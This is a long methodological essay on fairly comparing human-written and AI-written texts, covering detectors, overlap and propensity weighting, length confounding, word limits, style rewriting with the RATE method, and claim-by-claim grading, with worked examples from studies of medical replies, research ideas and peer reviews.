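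A detector's raw score can't always be used as a probability. *Who Writes What* (2025) lists how often older detectors gave human texts a score above 0.5. The share ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 99.3% for GLTR, so a GLTR score of 0.5 doesn't mean an even chance that a model wrote the text. An analyst who uses a detector for weighting should first recalibrate it on texts of known source from the same study.

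### How separable human and model prose are

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, tested whether human and model texts could be told apart when both continued the same opening. They gave six models about the first 500 words of texts from several genres, including news, fiction, blogs and academic writing, and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. A classifier then compared these continuations with the real ones using 66 features, such as word length, hedging phrases and the passive voice. It misclassified 4.2% of the models' texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as a model's. When the comparison was between human texts and those of a single model, accuracy was typically 93% to 98%.

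These figures depend on the model and the kind of text. A simpler classifier reached only about 75% accuracy on Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Accuracy also fell sharply on abstracts of research papers, which the classifiers had not been trained on. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports accuracies above 90% using style features alone, but only 79% for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

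Classifiers that can use the whole text do better. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human and all 200 AI-generated texts, so matching those texts on either detector's verdict would produce no human-AI pairs. A larger sample might contain a few pairs, because zero errors in 200 human texts is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

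*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models with a simple prompt on a much larger sample of 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English. In an equal mix of human and fully AI-generated texts, that one human document would have a weight of about 9,400.

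Removing differences in style alone would not restore overlap, because ideas also reveal the source. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. In a smaller sample, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised all of this prose as human and attributed 98% of the ideas to AI. It was less accurate on prose that a model had written or polished from a person's ideas, labelling 81% of it as AI, though some of those texts had been edited only very lightly.

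Human and model outputs can overlap poorly even if people and models don't differ in any deep way. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. A description detailed enough to separate people from models may therefore also separate one adviser from another, in which case two advisers' replies would fail the overlap condition too.

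#### Human texts that a model wrote

Some apparent overlap comes from mislabelled texts. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1,600 student reports from 2021 to 2025. The students' style moved closer to that of language models, most in the first and last fifths of the reports. Some students may have picked up the style from their reading, but others probably had a model write part of the report.

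Model-written texts mislabeled as human are a problem because weighting gives the most influence to human texts that look like a model's. Suppose a study collects 10,000 supposedly human texts, 200 of which a model wrote. With error rates like Gemini 4 Carbon's, the detector would flag about 194 of the 200 and only one of the 9,800 genuine texts. Nearly all the heavily weighted "human" texts would then be the model's, and the study would largely compare the model with itself.

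Texts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are mostly free of AI writing, so they make safer human baselines. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays from before the release to measure detectors' false positives. It found very few, though the rate rose when "mixed" labels counted as AI use along with "AI" labels. For newer baselines, researchers need to supervise the writing or at least ask the writers what tools they used.

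### A reversal from matching on length

Overlap can be poor even on a single feature. Suppose 1,000 people and a model each answer the same question, or 1,000 similar ones, and every answer is either 50 or 200 words long.

| Length | Human answers | Mean human rating | Model answers | Mean model rating | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 900 | 3.0 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 words | 100 | 4.2 | 950 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

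The overall averages are:

human: 0.90 × 3.0 + 0.10 × 4.2 = 3.12

model: 0.05 × 2.5 + 0.95 × 4.0 = 3.925

The model leads by 0.8 points. Yet the human answers have the higher rating at both lengths, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Matching on length therefore turns the model's lead into a human one, but its size depends on how much weight each length gets:

weighted to the model's lengths: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.215

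weighted to the human lengths: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.47

One-to-one matching gives yet another figure, a human lead of 0.3. There are only enough answers for 50 pairs of 50-word answers and 100 pairs of 200-word answers, so the analyst discards 1,700 of the 2,000 answers.

#### Who is in the matched groups

The people who wrote 200 words when most others wrote 50 were probably unusually diligent or knew more about the subject. At 200 words, the evaluation therefore compares some of the best human work with the model's ordinary work. The model's 50-word answers are also unusual, and may be refusals, misreadings of the question or answers with little content. At that length, the evaluation compares ordinary human answers with some of the model's worst. Both comparisons are likely to favour people.

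Suppose the 900 people who wrote short answers would have earned 3.6 on average if they had written 200 words, less than the diligent 100 but more than they earned with 50. Suppose also that the model's 50 short answers would have earned 3.0 at 200 words. With every answer at 200 words, the averages would be:

human: 0.90 × 3.6 + 0.10 × 4.2 = 3.66

model: 0.05 × 3.0 + 0.95 × 4.0 = 3.95

The model would lead by about 0.3, although matching at that length showed people ahead by 0.2. The data don't rule this out, because nobody observed what the 900 people would have written at greater length.

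The raw lead of 0.8 shows which source's answers judges rate more highly as they normally come, which is what someone choosing between the two services needs to know. The human lead of 0.2 is what we would expect if people wrote at the model's lengths and their long answers were all as good as those of the 100 who wrote at length unprompted. The human lead of 0.5 is what we would expect if the model wrote at human lengths and its short answers were all as poor as its present 50. Both scenarios are doubtful, so neither human lead is good evidence about which source is more able.

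The matched gaps are also less certain than the raw gap. The forum study compared 195 answers from doctors with 195 from ChatGPT. With the proportions above, a study of that size would have about 20 long human answers and 10 short model answers. If ratings at each length had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval would be about ±0.2 for the raw gap, ±0.4 for the gap weighted to the model's lengths and ±0.6 for the gap weighted to the human lengths. Neither matched gap would be distinguishable from zero.

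### Apparent violations of overlap

Sometimes overlap fails only because X contains features that an analyst doesn't need to adjust for. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) studies the effect of an attribute of a text, such as the effect of an email's politeness on how quickly it gets a reply. Polite and rude emails may also differ in topic, so the analyst has to adjust for topic. Adjusting for the whole text would account for topic, but the text also shows whether the email is polite, so no overlap would remain.

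They divide the text into the parts that depend only on the treatment, the parts that depend only on other things, such as topic, and the parts that depend on both. Their estimand is a controlled direct effect:

E[ E(Y | shared parts, other parts, do(A = 1)) − E(Y | shared parts, other parts, do(A = 0)) ]

Here A is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and "do" means setting the treatment rather than observing it. The "shared parts" are those that depend on both the treatment and other things. The outer average is over texts that had the treatment. The effect is the change in outcome from switching the treatment while holding the shared parts and the other parts fixed.

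The data can identify this effect under three conditions:

- The text contains every common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and its parts are related in the way just described.
- Overlap holds for the shared and other parts, once the analyst has set aside the parts that depend only on the treatment.
- Readers always perceive the attribute as the writer intended it.

Overlap for the whole text is not on the list.

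#### The estimator

Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict two outcomes for every text, one with the treatment and one without it, without labeling the parts of the text. If the treatment is that the reply comes from the model instead of an adviser, the outcomes are the ratings that a text with this content would get as the model's and as an adviser's. They then adjust only for these two predictions. This accounts for the difficulty of the letter, which affects ratings, but ignores an em dash that reveals the source and has no bearing on ratings, because it would leave both predictions unchanged.

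The next step estimates a propensity score, e, from the two predictions alone. The last step combines everything:

estimate = [sum over model texts of (rating − predicted human rating) − sum over human texts of e / (1 − e) × (rating − predicted human rating)] / number of model texts

The first sum compares the model's ratings with the ratings predicted for human texts with similar content. The second corrects for errors in those predictions, giving more weight to human texts that resemble the model's. At a propensity score of 0.9, for example, an error is multiplied by nine. The bias of the combined estimate depends on the product of the errors in the predicted ratings and the propensity scores, so the estimate can still be useful when both are moderately inaccurate.

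Gui and Veitch tested their estimator on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was a five-star review rather than a one- or two-star review, and they simulated the outcome so that the true effect was either 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the average error of their estimator ranged from 0.002 to 0.114. A simpler method that uses only the predicted outcomes had errors of 0.076 to 0.563, though it did slightly better in one setting. The simpler method's 95% intervals almost never contained the true effect. The intervals from their estimator contained it 57% to 87% of the time, which is still well short of 95%.

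They also applied the method to complaints about financial companies. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness raised the chance by 20 points, with an interval of 17 to 23. This interval is probably too narrow, given how often the intervals missed the true effect in the simulation.

#### What the estimand leaves out

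The estimand excludes any effect that passes through the shared parts, which depend on both the treatment and something else. This may be a small loss when the treatment is politeness, but when it is source, the excluded effect could be most of what the charity cares about. Suppose the model adds its warning about unpaid rent only when a tenant mentions withholding it. The warning is a shared part because it depends on both the source and the letter. The estimand therefore holds it fixed and gives the model no credit for including it when the tenant needed it.

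The condition about readers' perceptions also fits politeness better than source. Readers can usually tell whether an email is polite, but judges in a blind test may not know whether a human or a model wrote a reply.

The method also cannot fix a comparison in which overlap really fails. If the model's replies all contain useful advice that the advisers never give, and that content belongs to the shared parts, there is no human text from which to estimate how judges would rate it if it came from an adviser. The propensity scores based on the two predictions should then cluster near 0 and 1. Gui and Veitch recommend checking for this, but the check works only if the predictions are accurate.

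### Removing the treatment from the text's description

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for researchers to create the variation they want to study. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and strengthen one feature while the model writes. This can also change other properties of the text. In one example, a model asked to respond to a speaker at a council meeting supported a ban on leaf blowers. When the researchers strengthened a feature for insults, the model ridiculed the speaker and stopped supporting the ban. If readers respond differently to the two texts, either change could be the cause.

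To control for the rest of the text, Feldman and colleagues use an embedding, the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent text. They residualise it, which means predicting each number from the treatment and keeping only what the prediction doesn't explain. They do this because full embeddings predicted the treatment almost perfectly, which left no overlap, and a cruder embedding might miss the unwanted changes. A simpler variant rotates the embedding so that its first number captures the most variation, then drops that number.

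The bias that remains after adjustment is provably at most 2Lδ, where δ is the largest remaining distance between the two groups' other features and L is the most the outcome can change per unit of distance. For example, if the groups are still 0.1 units apart and each unit can change a rating by up to two points, the bias is at most 0.4 points. This bound is hard to apply in practice because nobody observes δ or L directly.

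In simulations with a true average effect of 5, the average bias was about 4 with full embeddings. Residualising reduced it to between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on which language model wrote the texts, and dropping the first number reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers generated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings. Residualising also failed badly for some features that responded poorly to steering. For one language model, the average bias with such features was 379, compared with 0.8 after dropping the first number.

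#### Applying residualisation to source

An analyst might be tempted to residualise embeddings of ordinary human and model replies in the same way. The length example shows why this can mislead. Human answers average 65 words and the model's average 192.5. Residualising length on source subtracts each group's own average:

| Answer | Words | Residualised length |
|---|---|---|
| Human, short | 50 | −15 |
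| Human, long | 200 | +135 |
| Model, short | 50 | −142.5 |
| Model, long | 200 | +7.5 |

Matching answers on length relative to what is usual for their source creates overlap by pairing long model answers with short human ones, so the comparison no longer holds word count equal. That may suit an estimand that counts the usual difference in length as part of the source, but it would be a serious mistake in a study that claims to compare answers of equal length.

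### Selecting the words that matter

Overlap can also fail when the text comes before the treatment, as a tenant's letter does. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) considers cases where only a few words influenced the treatment and the outcome. Irrelevant words can then make the two groups look far more separate than they are. If the receptionist sorted letters by whether they mentioned eviction, a model trained on the full text may also rely on street names and spelling mistakes that happened to be more common in one pile, and so produce scores near 0 and 1.

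Their method learns a weight for each word, with a penalty that favours using few words. To check whether the selection has missed a confounder, it predicts both treatment and outcome from the selected words, then measures whether the two sets of prediction errors are related. Under the method's assumptions, a relationship shows that the words are insufficient, but they may be insufficient even without one.

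Zhang and Cai tested this on intensive-care notes about patients with sepsis, using simulated treatments and outcomes. Across 200 repetitions, their method had an average error of 0.70 with inverse-probability weighting, against 0.94 to 1.39 for three rival methods. When the estimator also used outcome predictions, the error was 0.26, against 0.32 to 0.47 for the rivals. About 11% of their method's propensity scores fell outside the range 0.03 to 0.97, compared with 29% and 31% for two of the rivals. The third rival had only 1.5% outside that range but a larger error, so good overlap doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

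The method is less suitable when confounding is spread across the whole document. In a simulation of this case, weighting had an average error of 0.29 with word selection and 0.13 without it. The charity could therefore use the method if the receptionist sorted letters by a few telling words, but perhaps not if she responded to a general tone of distress.

### What to do when overlap fails

The charity can keep far more pairs by matching on fewer features, such as topic and broad length, instead of everything a detector can find. An omitted feature biases the result if it affects ratings and the study was supposed to hold it equal, but not if it has no effect on ratings or its effect is part of the difference under study. For example, Reinhart and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models use present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as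 people do, but a charity comparing the quality of legal advice has no obvious reason to match on those. The charity should choose which features to match on based on its estimand, before it sees how many pairs each choice leaves.

Evaluators can trim the sample by dropping outputs with extreme propensity scores. This makes the comparison more stable but changes the population it covers, and the choice of cut-off can matter a great deal. In the length example, the scores are 0.053 at 50 words and 0.905 at 200 words. Keeping scores from 0.05 to 0.95 retains every answer, while narrowing the range to 0.1 to 0.9 removes them all.

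Researchers who trim or match answers must report the new number and also limit their claim to the answers they kept. After one-to-one matching, the charity could say that human answers scored 0.3 points higher among the 15% of answers with a counterpart of the same length, but not that people write better answers in general once length is equal.

Clipping is a milder alternative that keeps every output but replaces scores beyond a set limit with the limit itself. With limits of 0.03 and 0.97, the weight of the human reply that had a weight of 100 would fall to 33, and the effective sample size of the 100 replies would rise from four to about 15. Clipping introduces bias, because that reply no longer has the full weight needed to represent the missing ones.

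The charity can also report bounds, which give the range of results compatible with the data and stated assumptions. Suppose it wants to know the gap in average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, if all 2,000 answers in the length example were 200 words long. It knows the ratings of the answers that were already that long. If it assumes nothing about how the others would be rated at 200 words, the human average could be anywhere from 1.32 to 4.92 and the model's from 3.85 to 4.05. The gap could then be anything from a human lead of 1.07 to a model lead of 2.73.

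Stronger assumptions narrow the range. Suppose that lengthening a source's short answers would not lower their average rating or raise it above the average for that source's existing long answers. The human average then lies between 3.12 and 4.2 and the model's between 3.925 and 4.0, so the result lies between a human lead of 0.28 and a model lead of 0.88. Either source could still lead, but the human lead could not be large. Readers may reject these assumptions, since padding, for instance, could make a short answer worse.

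Finally, the charity can generate new outputs by asking the model for shorter replies or giving advisers a minimum length. This provides evidence that reweighting old replies cannot, but the new replies are responses to a different task. They also may overlap only on the feature named in the instructions. Asking a model to write like a person doesn't guarantee overlap. The models in Reinhart and colleagues' study were instructed to match the human style, and the classifier still separated them from people. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models imitating particular people still formed distinct clusters on a two-dimensional map of the texts, though such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

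## Equalising outputs by word limits and rewriting

The charity can make replies alike before anyone judges them, instead of searching old files for comparable ones. It could limit their length, have a language model rewrite them in a common style, or split them into separate claims and ask experts to grade each one. These methods can produce comparable texts when the old files contain none, but they also change what the judges read.

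### Word limits

*Assessing Empathy in Large Language Models with Real-World Physician-Patient Interactions* (Luo, Warren and colleagues, 2024) used a word limit to compare ChatGPT with physicians at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The researchers collected 491 messages from men who had had surgery for prostate cancer, and the physicians' real replies, then asked ChatGPT to answer the same messages. ChatGPT wrote at length when given no limit, so they told it to stay within 100 words. Its replies then averaged 104 words, compared with 78 for the physicians' replies.

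Even with the word limit, ChatGPT's replies were a third longer than the human replies. In the Reddit forum study by Ayers and colleagues, the chatbot's answers were four times as long as the physicians', so the limit removed most of the usual difference.

A word limit that equalises average length can also leave individual pairs unequal. If the charity's advisers write 30, 80 and 130 words to three tenants and the model writes 80 to each, the averages match, but two of the three pairs differ by 50 words. The effects of these differences on the overall result cancel only if judges penalise the adviser's short reply as much as they reward the long one.

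A word limit does not remove other differences between replies. In one example, a patient who still needed a catheter asked when he could expect to urinate normally, and both replies had between 70 and 80 words. The physician wrote that patients need a catheter for six days on average, that this was day six, and that another week would be fine. ChatGPT sympathised, said the time depended on his circumstances and proposed a follow-up. A patient who compared the replies found ChatGPT's more empathetic because it recognised the concern and suggested a plan, though only the physician had answered the question. The physician also knew the date of the operation, and the researchers had told ChatGPT, but not the physicians, to be empathetic.

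Three patients who had undergone the same operation judged 70 such pairs without knowing the sources. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was −0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If their votes were split evenly between ChatGPT and the physicians, they were unanimous on about 14% of questions, whereas three people tossing coins would be unanimous on 25%. The researchers settled each question by majority vote, which hides this disagreement because three people choosing between two replies always produce a winner. They conclude that chatbots have the potential to surpass physicians in empathy, but these patients' votes are weak evidence for that.

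#### Which side a limit handicaps

A 100-word limit does not affect a physician who writes 78 words, but it forces a wordy model to leave something out. The comparison is still a fair test of the service patients would get if their hospital ran the model with the same limit. However, a researcher who used it to measure how good the model's advice can be would get an underestimate.

A maximum length low enough to constrain both sides can handicap people more than models. A model can shorten a reply in seconds, while an adviser needs time to decide what to cut and may not have it. Minimum lengths also tend to burden people. The diabetes specialists in Guo and colleagues' study mostly ignored a suggestion to write 150 to 250 words, and an adviser who obeyed a strict minimum might pad her reply.

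The charity could instead set the model's limit for each letter at the number of words the adviser used, so that every pair would have nearly equal lengths. But the limit would also reveal how much an experienced adviser thought the letter needed, and judging that is part of the skill under comparison. For example, a limit of 20 words would suggest that the query is routine.

### Rewriting in a common style

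Rewriting suits evaluations of research ideas, because a reader may want to judge the idea and not its author's English. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research proposal, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced proposals for comparison.

Before the judging, the team removed several differences between the AI's proposals and the researchers'. Both sets covered the same seven topics in the same proportions, so that judges would not mistake a fashionable topic for a better idea. Both also used the same template. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and a team member checked that the human proposals had kept their content.

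Expert reviewers who did not know the sources rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference was not significant. Style probably does not explain the novelty result, though the AI's proposals were still longer, at nearly 1,200 words against about 900.

A proposal can also sound better than it is. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from either people or the AI. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. After execution, ratings for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

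The first study's style control did make the proposals comparable as proposals, but reviewers have to guess how an experiment will turn out even when the proposal is perfectly neutral. The model is now more than two years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Human reviews in an AI's style

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a much newer model and reviews of draft papers. Its human baseline came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a paper in full before its author submits it to a journal. The service asks them for at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments. These reviewers had far more reason to try hard than volunteers on a medical forum. The study used all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 reviews (ten papers had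 two). Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymised paper and the reviewers' own guidelines, with no tools. In the tuned condition, it received instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. The researchers wrote those instructions before any judging and did not adjust them to the judges' scores. The matched condition compares reviewers more fairly, while the tuned condition shows what a journal could get from the software. The matched condition was still not perfectly equal, because the experts could consult supplementary files and Claude's training data might have included later versions of the papers.

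The main judge in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which comes from a different developer than Claude. GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times, so a bias towards whichever review came first could not produce a win by itself.

新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026) reports that the human review never won the overall comparison. Claude's reviews averaged 8.7 out of 10, and the experts' averaged 6.0. Claude also led in all seven areas that the judge compared separately, from methods to figures. In one of these areas, the use of sources, Claude won 62% of comparisons without web access and 100% with it.

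Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing the sources. They preferred the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgements. They agreed with one another 80% of the time and with GPT-5.5 87% of the time. Any judge that always picked the AI review would also agree with them 87% of the time, so the higher figure need not mean that editors think more like the AI than like other editors.

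With four votes for human reviews and 80% agreement, the editors must have split on three pairs, and two of them preferred the human review in only one of those. A majority therefore favoured the AI review in nine of the ten pairs. The 95% interval for nine out of ten runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the votes support the direction of the result much better than its size.

#### The length check

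To test whether Claude won by writing more, King and Worthington kept only the 44 pairs in which the two reviews had similar word counts. Claude won all 44, which gives a 95% interval of 92% to 100% for its win rate.

This check matches pairs on length, so the result covers only a third of them. It is still stronger than the check in the forum study, because these pairs really were similar in length. The experts who wrote as much as Claude were probably the more thorough ones, and even they lost every comparison, so length is unlikely to explain Claude's lead.

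#### The style check

AI judges can prefer text that an AI wrote. To test for this, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI's style while keeping their arguments, then repeated the judging. If GPT-5.5 had been rewarding Claude's prose, the rewritten reviews should have done better. None of them won, and 新智元 reports that their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87.

The drop of 0.06 is the sum of at least two effects. The new style may have raised the scores, while the rewriting may have lowered them by blurring a technical point or dropping an example. For example, the style could have added 0.3 points and the lost detail could have removed 0.36. But for style to explain the whole gap of about 2.7 points, the rewriting would have to have removed content worth about 2.7 points, which seems implausible for a model instructed to leave the arguments alone.

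The check is less informative about preferences unrelated to prose. A rewritten human review still makes the points that a person chose. If GPT-5.5 favours the kind of criticisms that language models tend to make, the human reviews would lose in any style. This is a real possibility, because Desai and colleagues found that a model could recognise AI ideas in human prose. A different developer's model may have the same preference.

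Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, raises this objection to the AI judge and adds that editors who have not read a paper as closely as its author or reviewers can't properly assess a review's scientific depth. King and Worthington repeated the overall comparison with the full paper given to the judge, and Dolan reports that the AI review still won at least 132 of 134 times. This result answers the complaint about missing context, but not the objection to using an AI judge.

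Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that a language model generated the dimensions on which the judge compared reviews, and that nobody checked these against dimensions devised by people. A model's list of what makes a good review may favour what models do well. For example, covering every figure and source is easier for software than for a person with two pages to fill. Human reviews averaged 2.95 for figures and tables, partly because many did not mention them, but this omission matters only if the figures had problems.

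Authors are in a better position to judge depth. Li cites one study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In a large conference trial that Li also cites, authors preferred AI reviews in more categories but complained of nitpicking and weak judgement of the big picture. Li accepts that authors have their own bias, because they may prefer the review that asks for the least work. King and Worthington did not measure whether following the reviews improved the papers, which would be the equivalent of carrying out the research ideas.

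### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate the intended effect of a rewrite from its side effects. It studies reward models, which are trained to score a language model's responses roughly as people would. Developers use these scores to train language models, so they want to know whether a reward model responds, for example, to length itself.

Comparing the average scores of long and short responses confounds length with anything that tends to accompany it, such as better research. Asking a language model to shorten each long response, and comparing the two versions, holds the topic and the writer constant. But the model may also correct spelling, change the tone or tidy the formatting without being asked, and the comparison will then include the effects of those changes.

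RATE has the model rewrite the text a second time, back to its original length. It then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites. Suppose a long text contains typing errors, and the rewriter always corrects them:

| Version | Length | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Long | Yes | 3.0 |
| First rewrite | Short | No | 3.4 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Long | No | 3.6 |

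The two methods give opposite answers:

one rewrite: 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4

two rewrites: 3.6 − 3.4 = +0.2

With the single rewrite, length appears to lower the score by 0.4 points, because the comparison is between a long text full of errors and a short clean one. The double rewrite compares two clean texts and shows that length raises the score by 0.2 points. The errors lowered the original's score by 0.6 points, the difference between the two estimates.

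Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where the true effect should be about zero. They took film reviews, added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel, and estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected a reward model's score. In one example, with errors in 30% of the words, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would therefore make the initial vowel appear to lower the score by two points. As the researchers added more errors, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

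#### Two assumptions

The proof that RATE is unbiased relies on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If it corrects spelling both when shortening and when lengthening a text, the corrections cancel. But a model asked to lengthen a reply about eviction might add a useful deadline, which it would be unlikely to do when shortening one. Part of the 0.2 points in the example could then be due to the deadline rather than the length.

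The second assumption is that the unintended changes add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the attribute under study. Suppose instead that typing errors lower a long text's score by 0.6 points but a short text's by only 0.2, perhaps because the long text contains more of them. With the errors left in, the short text would score 3.2 and the long one 3.0. The long text would then score 0.2 points lower than the short one when both contain errors, but 0.2 points higher when both are clean. RATE would measure only the increase, because it never compares texts that contain errors.

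The direction of the first rewrite can also matter, because shortening long responses may change their scores by a different amount than lengthening short ones. An analyst should start from the long replies of the charity's model to learn how it would do if it wrote less, and from the advisers' short replies to learn how they would do if they wrote more.

#### Length bias in reward models

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than they did with the naive method. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

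NCSOFT designed one of the reward models to correct biases in an earlier one, including a bias towards length. RATE suggests that the new model reduced the length bias by less than the naive method indicated, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity instead. A developer who relies on a naive measure of bias can therefore correct for the wrong thing.

These results concern reward models rather than human judges. They also depend on whether the rewriter, GPT-4o, lengthened responses with filler or with useful content.

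#### Applying the method to human and AI texts

King and Worthington's style check used a single rewrite. A RATE version would have Claude rewrite each human review in an AI's style and then back into a human style, and would compare those two versions. If the reviews averaged 5.93 originally, 5.87 in the AI style and 5.60 after the second rewrite, the AI style would have raised scores by 0.27 points and the rewriting itself would have lowered them by 0.33. The single rewrite would have hidden this preference for AI prose, but the preference would explain only a tenth of Claude's lead.

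Si and colleagues avoided part of the problem by rewriting both the human and the AI proposals, so that both received any polish the rewriter added. Rewriting could still affect the two groups differently. A model may find little to change in a text that a similar model wrote, but may remove an unusual argument from a human one. It may also improve clumsy human prose more than prose that was already clear.

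Neither word limits nor rewriting can turn a human text into one that a model would have written. A rewrite changes the wording but not the advice, so it measures the effect of style, not source. If the charity had its model restyle the advisers' replies, it would be comparing the model's advice with the advisers' advice in the model's prose. That comparison is useful if the charity is considering the model as an editor, but tenants would receive neither the advisers' own letters nor the model's independent advice. If tenants value the advisers' plain manner, restyling is also over-control, because it removes part of what the evaluation should measure.

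Someone who knows the subject needs to check the rewrites. The charity could give a housing solicitor the original and rewritten versions of a sample of replies, without saying which came first, and ask them to list the advice in each. If the rewritten replies omit the instruction to contact the court by Friday, more restyling will not make the comparison fairer.

### Grading separate claims

Evaluators can also leave the texts unaltered and have graders judge one claim at a time. A long answer then gets no credit simply for being long, and polished prose is less likely to make a weak argument look strong.

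King and Worthington used this method to check accuracy. They split the human reviews and those from Claude's matched condition into specific statements about the papers, hid the source, and had a model compare each statement with the manuscript. The model counted a statement as wrong only if the manuscript directly contradicted it, such as a complaint about missing robustness checks that the paper in fact describes. According to 新智元, the model judged 152 of 956 human statements (15.9%) and 57 of 1,039 Claude statements (5.5%) to be wrong. At least one wrong statement appeared in 64.2% of the human reviews and 37.1% of Claude's.

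People rechecked 90 of these verdicts and agreed with 87. The other three had wrongly gone against Claude. The checker also caught all 258 false sentences that the researchers planted by changing a few words. This is good evidence that the experts misdescribed the papers more often than Claude did. However, the check only detects false statements, so it doesn't count against a reviewer who writes only that the framing could be clearer, or one who overlooks a fatal flaw.

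#### Reviews of Nature-family papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for accuracy and other qualities. The scientists spent 469 hours on the ratings, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the AI criticisms, working from the version of each paper before peer review.

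The scientists, whose expertise matched the papers' subfields, first judged whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a composite of all three judgements, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and each paper's top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2% (P = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human.

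The separate questions show why this happened. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Some invented percentages illustrate how a less accurate reviewer can come out ahead, if the composite is the share of criticisms that pass all three tests:

human: 90% correct × 60% of those significant × 90% of those well supported = 49%

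AI: 80% correct × 80% of those significant × 95% of those well supported = 61%

A single overall rating would have hidden the AI's extra errors, which an editor might care about more than its better evidence.

Comparing the AI with the top-rated human favours the human side, because the researchers identified this reviewer from the ratings themselves, and the best of three reviewers on a given paper is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Other parts of the design favoured the AI. The AI's instructions required a claim followed by supporting quotations and comments, whereas the journals' reviewers wrote in their own way and did not know that anyone would grade their evidence, so some of the AI's advantage on evidence may come from the format.

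#### How a limit on claims can help

The researchers also limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human reviews 8.8. This limit can raise the AI reviewers' scores, because the score is an average over criticisms. Suppose a reviewer has nine criticisms, five good and four trivial. She would score 56% by submitting all nine but 100% by submitting only the five good ones, even though she knows no more about the paper.

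Counting good criticisms instead favours longer reviews. If the top-rated people wrote as many criticisms as the average human reviewer, and GPT-5.2 as many as the average AI reviewer, the people made about 4.2 that passed all the tests (48.2% of 8.8) and GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 (60.0% of 4.2). An author might prefer the human review if trivial comments are easy to ignore, or the AI's if every comment must be answered.

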